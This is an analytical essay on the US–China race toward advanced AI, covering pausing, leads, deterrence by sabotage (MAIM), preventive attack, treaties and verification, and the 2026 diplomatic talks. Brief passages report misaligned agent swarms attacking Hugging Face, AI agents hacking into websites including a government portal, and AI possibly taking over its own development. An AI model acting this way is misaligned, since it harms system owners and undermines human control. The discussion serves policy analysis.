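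A wide lead makes it easier to pause development, because a government that is two years ahead can stop for six months without letting its rival draw level. But its leaders still have to believe in the danger. A president who thought warnings about superintelligence were exaggerated would relax about China with a two-year lead, but probably wouldn't pause.

### Can a lead last?

A lead also has to last until the leader needs it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by the policy researchers Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Advancing the frontier then takes more resources than catching up, especially if the follower can train on answers from the leader's model. A follower can also steal the leader's model or damage its data centres.

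Aschenbrenner agreed that the United States would lose its lead unless laboratories became much more secure. In June 2024, he predicted that without better security they would leak the key methods for AGI within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and Paul Christiano's remark that November about inadequate security suggests that the laboratories had not improved enough. Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead therefore depends on a condition that the leading companies do not appear to have met, although nobody has confirmed the theft of a frontier model.

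If followers depend on copying, however, a pause hurts the leader less than it seems to. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have nothing better to copy. They could still catch up, but to get ahead they would have to make the next advances themselves, which is slower. The leader might therefore lose its lead without falling far behind. It is unclear how much slower Chinese developers would become.

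### What would the winner gain?

Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would do this. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no great advantage over one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, such as drones, and factories take time to build even with better software. An intelligence explosion could open a much wider gap. But it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

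Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raised similar doubts in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asked which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asked why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

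These doubts weaken the case for racing and make pausing look less risky. If being a few months behind is not a disaster, a country with a four-month lead can accept a six-month delay, because it would fall only two months behind and could then catch up. A narrow lead is a poor basis for safety mainly if small leads are decisive.

Even if the United States won the race safely, a superintelligence that worked perfectly could frighten the Chinese government more than a faulty one, because it would carry out American orders. This is part of the trap that Katzke and Futerman describe, since the belief that makes Washington want to race also gives Beijing a reason to see Washington's success as a threat to its survival.

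Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once it was clear the United States would win the race. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share AI's peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. But nobody could make the United States keep its promise if it had a decisive advantage. Even if one president kept it, the next might not. This would also worry American allies, who would depend on the same promise.

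Americans might also have reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues accept Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator emerge in the United States. Katzke and Futerman list the three main dangers of a race as war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Someone who thinks democracies would use such power better than dictatorships may still prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. That is a reason to want China not to win, which is compatible with neither side racing.

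### Is it worth racing for a lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest, even if it cares about nobody else. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind and change the payoffs in two steps. The table shows what a country gets in each case. The numbers show only which results are better than others.

| | Original payoffs | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
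| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is best whatever the rival does. This is true only if "best" rules out ties. In the last column, a country does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race.

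Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two points that the argument needs. Cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research. If these made mutual restraint worth even slightly more than 3, the countries would be in an assurance game, where each is willing to hold back if it trusts the other enough. A country's choice also affects its rival's. If Washington races, it can persuade Beijing to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think either country is fully racing to AGI yet.

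They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a situation they consider unrealistic. Aschenbrenner thought the United States should assume that China would eventually make an all-out effort. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether American restraint would influence China. Restraint could have some influence now, while China's plans are mostly about using AI, but it would have much less if China had already put its best laboratories and chips into a single AGI project.

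### Different ways to get ahead

A country can widen its lead by speeding up, by slowing its rival down or by keeping its secrets. In the invented example below, Arden would reach AGI in 24 months and Boral in 28. Arden wants a ten-month lead so that it can pause for six months and still be ahead. Better security would slow Arden's work by a month.

| How Arden widens its lead | Arden could reach AGI in | Boral reaches AGI in | Arden reaches AGI after a six-month pause in |
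| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It speeds up | 18 months | 28 months | 24 months |
| It slows Boral down | 24 months | 34 months | 30 months |
| It protects its secrets | 25 months | 35 months | 31 months |

The lead is the same in each case, but if Arden speeds up, the pause only cancels out the time it had saved. That might still be worthwhile, since researchers would have six months with a much more capable model. But everyone else would have less time to prepare for that model, and if Arden's government changed its mind about the pause, AGI would arrive six months earlier than if Arden had never hurried. Boral might also learn from Arden's products and speed up, which would bring both countries closer to the danger without increasing Arden's lead.

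Slowing Boral down, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, gives Arden more time without bringing AGI any closer. But it is also openly hostile, and Boral may respond by building its own chip industry, refusing to cooperate on safety and giving AI a higher priority.

Protecting secrets is probably the least provocative choice, because few governments can openly object when a rival tightens its own security. It also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. But it makes it harder for outsiders to check what the leader is doing, and for safety researchers in different companies and countries to learn from one another.

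Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to tighten security, slow China down and speed up its own work. But the danger he hoped to reduce comes mainly from the speed of the race, so it would be safer to rely on security and, more cautiously, on slowing China than on speeding up.

### What safety costs in lead time

American politicians often object to safety rules by arguing that they would hand the race to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to calculate how much such rules would set America back. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make the largest developers publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, and report dangerous results to the government. They also protect employees who reveal violations.

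Alexander guessed that the tests would cost a developer about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training GPT-6 would probably cost. People at AI laboratories told him that extra staff, complexity and delays would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

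He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules made training 2 percent more expensive, the advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. By his conversion of computing power into time, this would shorten the lead by about three to six days.

| Extra cost of training | Remaining advantage in computing power | Lead time lost |
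| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten separate rules costing 10% each | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |

Alexander also considered what would happen if his estimate were off by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. The last row shows that safety rules could then use up a lead like the one Epoch AI measured, but nobody had proposed anything close to that. He also cited calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling good chips to China could reduce the American advantage to about twofold. By his conversion, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, far more than any of the safety laws he examined would.

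The estimate assumes that computing power mostly determines how good a model is, and that the tests don't find anything. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer loses the most time repairing it or keeping it off the market. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 covered only part of its work, but it lasted longer than the three to six days in Alexander's calculation. A six-month delay like Aschenbrenner's would be thirty to sixty times as long as Alexander's figure.

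The estimate is a good answer to people who say that the United States can't test its models without losing its lead, but it doesn't show that the country could keep that lead if it had to act on bad results.

Some safety work may even widen a lead. Alexander mentions that SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect their weights, and that tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. A small rule that prevents an accident could also save the industry from much harsher rules afterwards. And if both sides adopt a safety method, adopting it doesn't shrink the lead. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Neither superpower wanted the other to lose control of its bombs, and governments should feel the same way about a rival's superintelligence.

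### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

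Amodei didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He noted that some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
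- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could learn more from current models, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

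Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington in his essay not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to foreign data centres. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. The main difference from Aschenbrenner's approach is that Amodei would widen the lead by holding China back and guarding secrets, and then use some of it to slow down at home.

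Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice the American lead. But it would be hard to gain an extra year or two and keep that lead unless China slowed down too. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would lose twelve months of progress. Starting seven months ahead, they would end up five months behind. If export controls and better security slowed Chinese developers by a third over the same period, China would lose eight months and the United States would stay about three months ahead. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the plan relies on restricting China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down as well, according to NDTV's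 *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but President Trump dismissed it the next day. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to keep the American lead. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd. This criticism has some merit, since a slowdown by the United States alone could easily use up its lead. It is weaker against the whole plan, which combines the slowdown with restrictions on China and an attempt to reach an agreement.

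Bauschard criticised the plan from the opposite direction. He agreed that the United States couldn't stop while China continued, but he thought Amodei had asserted, without really showing, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He also thought Amodei had said too little about how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

China reacted within two days. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times argued that excluding China would make it more likely that someone would lose control of AI. The Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

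Beijing wants American chips, so it would have objected to the essay however good its arguments were. But the criticism identifies a real problem, because Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation while the rest of his plan requires China to stay behind. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits meant to preserve an American advantage. Cooperation may still be possible, since the two governments agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents while American export controls remained in place. However, such a channel requires much less of China than a limit on how fast it may develop AI.

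Amodei's interests also deserve some suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and an agreed slowdown could protect the companies already in front. But Anthropic has let outside evaluators in without waiting for its competitors, and in November 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would bind Anthropic as well. They would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace the development of frontier models, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

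In the same essay he admitted that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also speeds up the whole field. An American law limiting the speed of AI development would ease that problem at home, because no American company could overtake the others by ignoring the limit. The law wouldn't apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so Congress would have to decide how many months of the American lead it was willing to give up.

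## Would the side that is behind attack or accept a deal?

A country that is behind can try to catch up, attack the leader's AI programme, or negotiate. How much it fears losing affects both the chance of an attack and the chance of a deal. If countries believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage, an attack becomes more tempting and agreements become harder to keep.

### When would an attack pay?

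In the simplest account, a preventive attack pays if

L × r > C

where L is the loss that the attacker fears from its rival's victory, r is the amount by which the attack reduces the chance of that victory, and C is the cost of attacking.

Suppose Boral is behind and considers firing missiles at Arden's data centres. The strike would cut Arden's chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent, so r is 0.2. Boral expects to lose 10 from retaliation and sanctions. It also sees a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 1,000, which adds 20, so its total expected loss from striking is 30. If a victory for Arden only meant lost exports and prestige, worth 20, the strike would save Boral 4, so it would not attack. But if the victory would give Arden a decisive advantage, which Boral counts as a loss of 200, the strike would save it 40, and Boral would attack even if Arden's AI were the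 same in both cases.

Boral could also sabotage Arden's training runs in secret. Suppose this costs only 5 but reduces Arden's chance of winning by just 5 percentage points. The table shows how much each kind of attack saves Boral, depending on how sure it is that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

| How sure Boral is | Loss it fears | Saved by secret sabotage (cost 5) | Saved by a missile strike (cost 30) |
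| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 110 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 100% | 200 | 10 | 40 |

If Boral thought the odds were even, it would choose sabotage but not missiles. It would have to be more than 72 percent sure about the decisive advantage for a missile strike to be worthwhile. These results rest on invented figures and are very sensitive to the risk of nuclear war. If that risk were 5 percent instead of 2, the expected loss from a strike would be 60, and Boral wouldn't launch one even if it were certain about the advantage.

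Boral also has to decide when to act. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that rivals would have limited time before the leader gained a permanent advantage, perhaps by building missile defences or swarms of drones. States would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's data centres before then. But a government would have little evidence early on that it needed to attack, and if it waited for proof of an intelligence explosion, that proof may come too late.

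History gives some reason to expect that the side that is behind would not attack. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). It held back, even though it had an overwhelming nuclear advantage and everyone understood what an atomic bomb could do, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A country considering an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would have more reason to hold back, both because of the rival's weapons and because nobody can predict AI's effects.

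Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND applied research on preventive war to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that leaders would feel strong pressure to attack only if they held several beliefs at once, including that AGI would greatly shift the balance of power and that an attack would work, with consequences they could bear. If three such beliefs were independent and each had an even chance of being held, leaders would hold all three only one time in eight. But the beliefs probably aren't independent, because a leader terrified of losing will want to believe that an attack would work.

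### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

How much a nuclear-armed country has to fear depends largely on whether its weapons would still protect it. Aschenbrenner thought they wouldn't. He imagined sensors that could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through.

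According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. A threatened country could build decoys, move its launchers more often, or build more of them.

A simple calculation supports Fearon, because a disarming attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 300 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three launchers survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent, at least one would still survive about a quarter of the time. This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. These odds wouldn't apply to an attacker that could disable the whole command network at once, or switch off the weapons remotely, as Aschenbrenner suggested.

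If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard has much less reason to attack, since losing the AI race wouldn't leave it defenceless. It could respond to a more capable rival by adding launchers, which is far less dangerous than bombing data centres. But even a mistaken fear of a first strike can be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that states with this fear might be quick to launch in a crisis. Weaker states that are losing ground might also be tempted to automate the decision to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

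### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

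The process has four steps:

1. **Detection.** Spies watch a rival's AI projects by hacking its employees' phones and messages or recruiting insiders. They look for a project that could give the rival a monopoly on power, or that its makers might not be able to control.
2. **Threat.** Each side lets the other know that it is able and willing to disable such a project. Both must understand this in advance, or an attack could look like the start of a war.
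3. **Sabotage.** If the project continues, the rival acts in secret. It might corrupt the training data, alter the weights, or make the chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
4. **Escalation.** If secret sabotage isn't enough, the attacker moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missiles. The last step is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

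Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because AI projects are hard to protect. A data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and the rival could sabotage it during construction. Even when finished, it would be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It compares MAIM to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It proposes that states similarly agree not to fortify their AI data centres, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The standoff is not meant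 to last for decades. It would delay superintelligence and give both sides a reason to accept inspections, since a state that could show its project was harmless would be less likely to have it sabotaged.

MAIM therefore needs both sides to be vulnerable. The better American laboratories protect themselves, the harder it is for China to threaten them. This conflicts with the aim of preventing theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want better security against terrorists and other "rogue actors", but a defence that stops a leading intelligence agency from stealing a model would probably also stop it from altering one.

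### Would the threat work?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may not be able to tell when a project has become intolerable. Even if it can, it can't be sure that sabotage will stop the project for long.

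This uncertainty matters more for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence, because the punishment is smaller. Suppose Arden would gain 10 from a successful bid for dominance. If Boral's sabotage would waste an investment of 3, the sabotage must have at least a 77 percent chance of success to make the bid unattractive. If Arden instead risked losing 1,000 in a nuclear war, a chance of war of about 1 percent would be enough. Boral could threaten something worse than sabotage, but then it would be relying on ordinary military deterrence.

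Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Training runs often go wrong by accident, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps to hide an attack. But a government that thinks its model has a software bug will fix the bug and try again. If it wrongly blames a real bug on its rival, it may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to build a bomb. A few months' delay might matter more in an AI race, where a lead can be that short, but an attack could also persuade the victim to spend far more on AI.

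*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, raises a more basic problem. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate if its enemy attacks, so both are safest if neither attacks. Under MAIM, a state may have to attack first, even though its rival has only built an AI system. Such an attack could easily start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

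Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, because hacking can disrupt a project with little diplomatic damage, and they want both sides to define the steps of escalation in advance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence doesn't require a perfectly clear line and that an attempt to fully automate AI research would be the natural trigger.

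That trigger is more specific than "a destabilising project", but companies are handing research over to AI gradually, so a rival would still have to decide how much automation to allow before attacking. It would find an early attack hard to justify, but if it waited too long, the attack might fail.

A government that is behind and can break into a rival's systems to alter a model's weights can probably copy them too. If it mainly wanted to catch up, it might prefer to steal the weights, because a copy would narrow the gap while sabotage would only slow the leader down. MAIM is therefore a plausible description of what frightened governments might do, but a weak reason to expect them to leave each other alone.

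### Taiwan

If China wanted to slow American AI without striking the United States, Taiwan would be an obvious target, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors there. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that Beijing might speed up plans to invade the island, or target weak points in the chip supply chain, if it came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival. They didn't think Beijing saw it that way yet. Aschenbrenner compared Taiwan's position to Berlin's in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been there.

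But invading Taiwan would be a slow way to stop an AI project. The United States would keep the chips it already had. If the fivefold advantage that Epoch AI found in 2025 still held, American developers could keep it until their chips wore out or China made enough of its own. An invasion might not even delay an intelligence explosion already under way. In the formula, a war over Taiwan would have a very high cost and, in the short run, little effect on who won the AI race.

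An attack could still become more likely. China would also lose access to Taiwanese chips in a war, which gives it a reason not to attack, but American export controls and China's own chip industry are reducing that loss. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

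The greater danger is probably a war that starts over Taiwan's status and that the AI race makes harder to stop. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could seriously disrupt relations between their countries, according to the Chinese account in RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). By the same account, Trump replied that the United States doesn't support Taiwanese independence, wording that American diplomats have used for years.

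### Why a bargain can fail even if both sides want one

An attack harms both sides, so both should prefer a settlement. In the first example, a fully convinced Boral that attacked would avoid a loss of 40 but suffer a loss of 30, for a net gain of 10. If the attack would make Arden lose 50, any payment from Arden to Boral between 10 and 50 would leave both better off than an attack.

Fearon explained why states sometimes miss such bargains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Each side may exaggerate its strength, and neither can easily prove its claims. A state that is growing stronger also can't bind itself to be generous later. Arden could pay Boral today, but nobody could make it keep a promise to treat Boral well after winning a decisive advantage. A workable deal would therefore have to give the weaker side something at once or leave it strong enough to enforce the deal.

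Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might monitor arms control agreements or let countries make binding commitments. But a country would have to trust the AI that did the monitoring, and both sides need an agreement before such systems exist.

### The case against a treaty in a tight race

Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty would fail if the race was close. He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that a lead of a few months could be permanent. It would be tempted to break the treaty by starting a secret crash programme, and it would fear that its rival was about to do the same.

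Aschenbrenner contrasted this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each, one of them gains little by secretly building another 100. But if both have agreed to have none, 100 secret warheads could be decisive. He thought limits on AI would be more like the second case. He also mentioned the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships while naval technology was changing fast. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

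The temptation to cheat on a treaty depends on how much a country could gain and how likely it is to be caught in time. Suppose the treaty is worth 2 to each side, and a country that cheats gains 10 if it goes undetected but loses 5 if its rival catches it in time. Cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of being caught is at least about 53 percent. If a head start is useful but not decisive, and is worth only 4, a chance of about 22 percent is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors therefore have to be much better at catching cheaters if governments believe that a small lead is decisive.

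Inspectors also have to be quick. If they take five months to find a secret project and the other side needs another month to restart its own, the cheater has a six-month head start. That's tolerable if a decisive advantage takes two years to build, but not if it takes three months.

Hendrycks and colleagues are equally sceptical of a voluntary halt. They expect armed forces to want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and they think a treaty without inspections or a threat of force would be ineffective. The history of the ban on biological weapons supports their view. The Soviet Union signed the ban, which had no system of inspections, in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

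### Bargaining with the loser

Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to offer China a deal once an American victory was certain, partly to discourage a last attempt to sabotage American AI.

The timing is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the moment when China realised it was about to lose for good would also be its last chance to attack. He notes in a footnote that China would have a great incentive to strike at that point. The plan works only if Chinese leaders prefer an American promise, which nobody could force the United States to keep, to the gamble of attacking.

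The United States would also have to prove that it was far ahead without revealing how it got there, perhaps by letting Chinese experts set tasks for its system and watch it solve them. China might suspect a trick or learn enough from the demonstration to catch up. After the deal, American inspectors could check Chinese data centres, but China would have no way to check on or restrain a United States with a decisive advantage.

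Aschenbrenner took nuclear weapons as his model. The United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs. This worked fairly well with weaker countries, but not with the main rival. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. In 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, the two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

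### Do near-equals have more reason to agree?

Brundage and Werner think the United States should seek a deal because it can't prevent China from getting very capable AI. Chip controls have slowed China down, but Brundage and Werner see this as only a delay, because China has enough skilled engineers and Washington can't keep computing power from it forever.

Countries with nearly equal AI projects have several reasons to bargain. Neither can dictate terms, each can hurt the other, and both suffer if either loses control of its AI. Each also has something to offer, such as test methods, information about incidents or a slower pace. The case for a deal is strong if a small lead isn't decisive, because each side would remain strong enough to punish cheating. In that case, modest limits could also be safer than a complete ban, since a cheater would gain less over a rival that still had powerful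 AI.

The same closeness could tempt either side to cheat, as Aschenbrenner feared, if a lead of a few months really would be decisive. Brundage and Werner don't solve this problem, but they recommend that Washington reassure Beijing that it won't use AI to undermine Communist rule. They also recommend that it take useful steps without waiting for a treaty, such as fixing flaws in software that everyone uses. They argue that the best time to negotiate is before China puts its full industrial strength behind AI.

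Two sides that are nearly equal may be in something close to an assurance game, in which each will hold back if it trusts the other enough. Inspections could then create enough trust for a deal. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, a deal would need penalties as well as inspections.

### What would inspectors have to see?

Satellites could count missile silos in 1972, but AI projects are much harder to monitor. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking computing power, the part of an AI project that is hardest to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 needs about 150 megawatts of power, as much as a small city, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A training run that takes three months on such a cluster would take two and a half years at a hidden site with a tenth as many chips.

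Inspectors would first need to know where the chips were. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. They describe how sellers could record the location of every advanced chip, tamper-evident cameras could show that it stayed there, and the chip itself could report its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. But many chips have already disappeared from official records. If smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, which is CNAS's middle estimate, that one year's smuggling could in principle have filled a large secret cluster.

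Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for, because a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one that runs thousands of automated AI researchers. That matters because an intelligence explosion might come from AI finding better algorithms rather than from one enormous training run. An agreement to prevent it would need inspectors who could tell the two uses apart without getting a chance to steal a company's methods.

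Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a data centre's code on site and report only whether the centre was building a prohibited model. They call the idea speculative. Both countries would have to trust the AI, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

Governments have solved similar problems, but slowly. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments, an experiment that Brundage and Werner recommend as a model. It helped to verify a treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The treaty was signed in 1974 but took effect only in 1990. A limit on chips would also become less useful unless the two sides kept lowering it, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given model needs.

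Different deals need different kinds of inspection. A promise to report accidents requires very little, while a limit on training requires an accurate count of chips. To stop a secret intelligence explosion, inspectors would need detailed and nearly continuous access to the most valuable data centres in both countries, which neither government has publicly offered.

### From Beijing to Washington

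Some of the pressure for restraint in 2026 came from the companies' own employees, who issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, two months before Amodei's essay of nearly the same name. Such a letter can embarrass an employer, but it doesn't bind a company or a government.

The American and Chinese governments had already agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. That would be a benefit even without a treaty, although China could learn about the United States in the same way.

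The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men have influence, but under this arrangement they have to divide their attention between AI safety and tariffs, and either side could suspend the talks over a trade dispute.

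During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The statements don't oblige either country to limit a model, admit an inspector or report any particular event.

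The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves. It is unclear how either government could convince the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. The example is realistic because OpenAI's agents have already hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

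A phone line between governments helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The investor Stephen Wu, also quoted by The Straits Times, asked who would sit at each end of the AI channel and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model. A theft would be a good test of the channel, because the country responsible would have strong reasons not to discuss it.

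### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, and that he wanted to avoid misunderstandings. Sharing test methods is a sensible place to start, since a government gives up little by helping its rival notice that a model is dangerous. But neither side would have to act on the results.

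Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule, but probably not the second. It's also unclear how much a human would have to do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

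China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the official news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese account mentions no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The evidence for a rule on military decisions is therefore mainly Bessent's statement.

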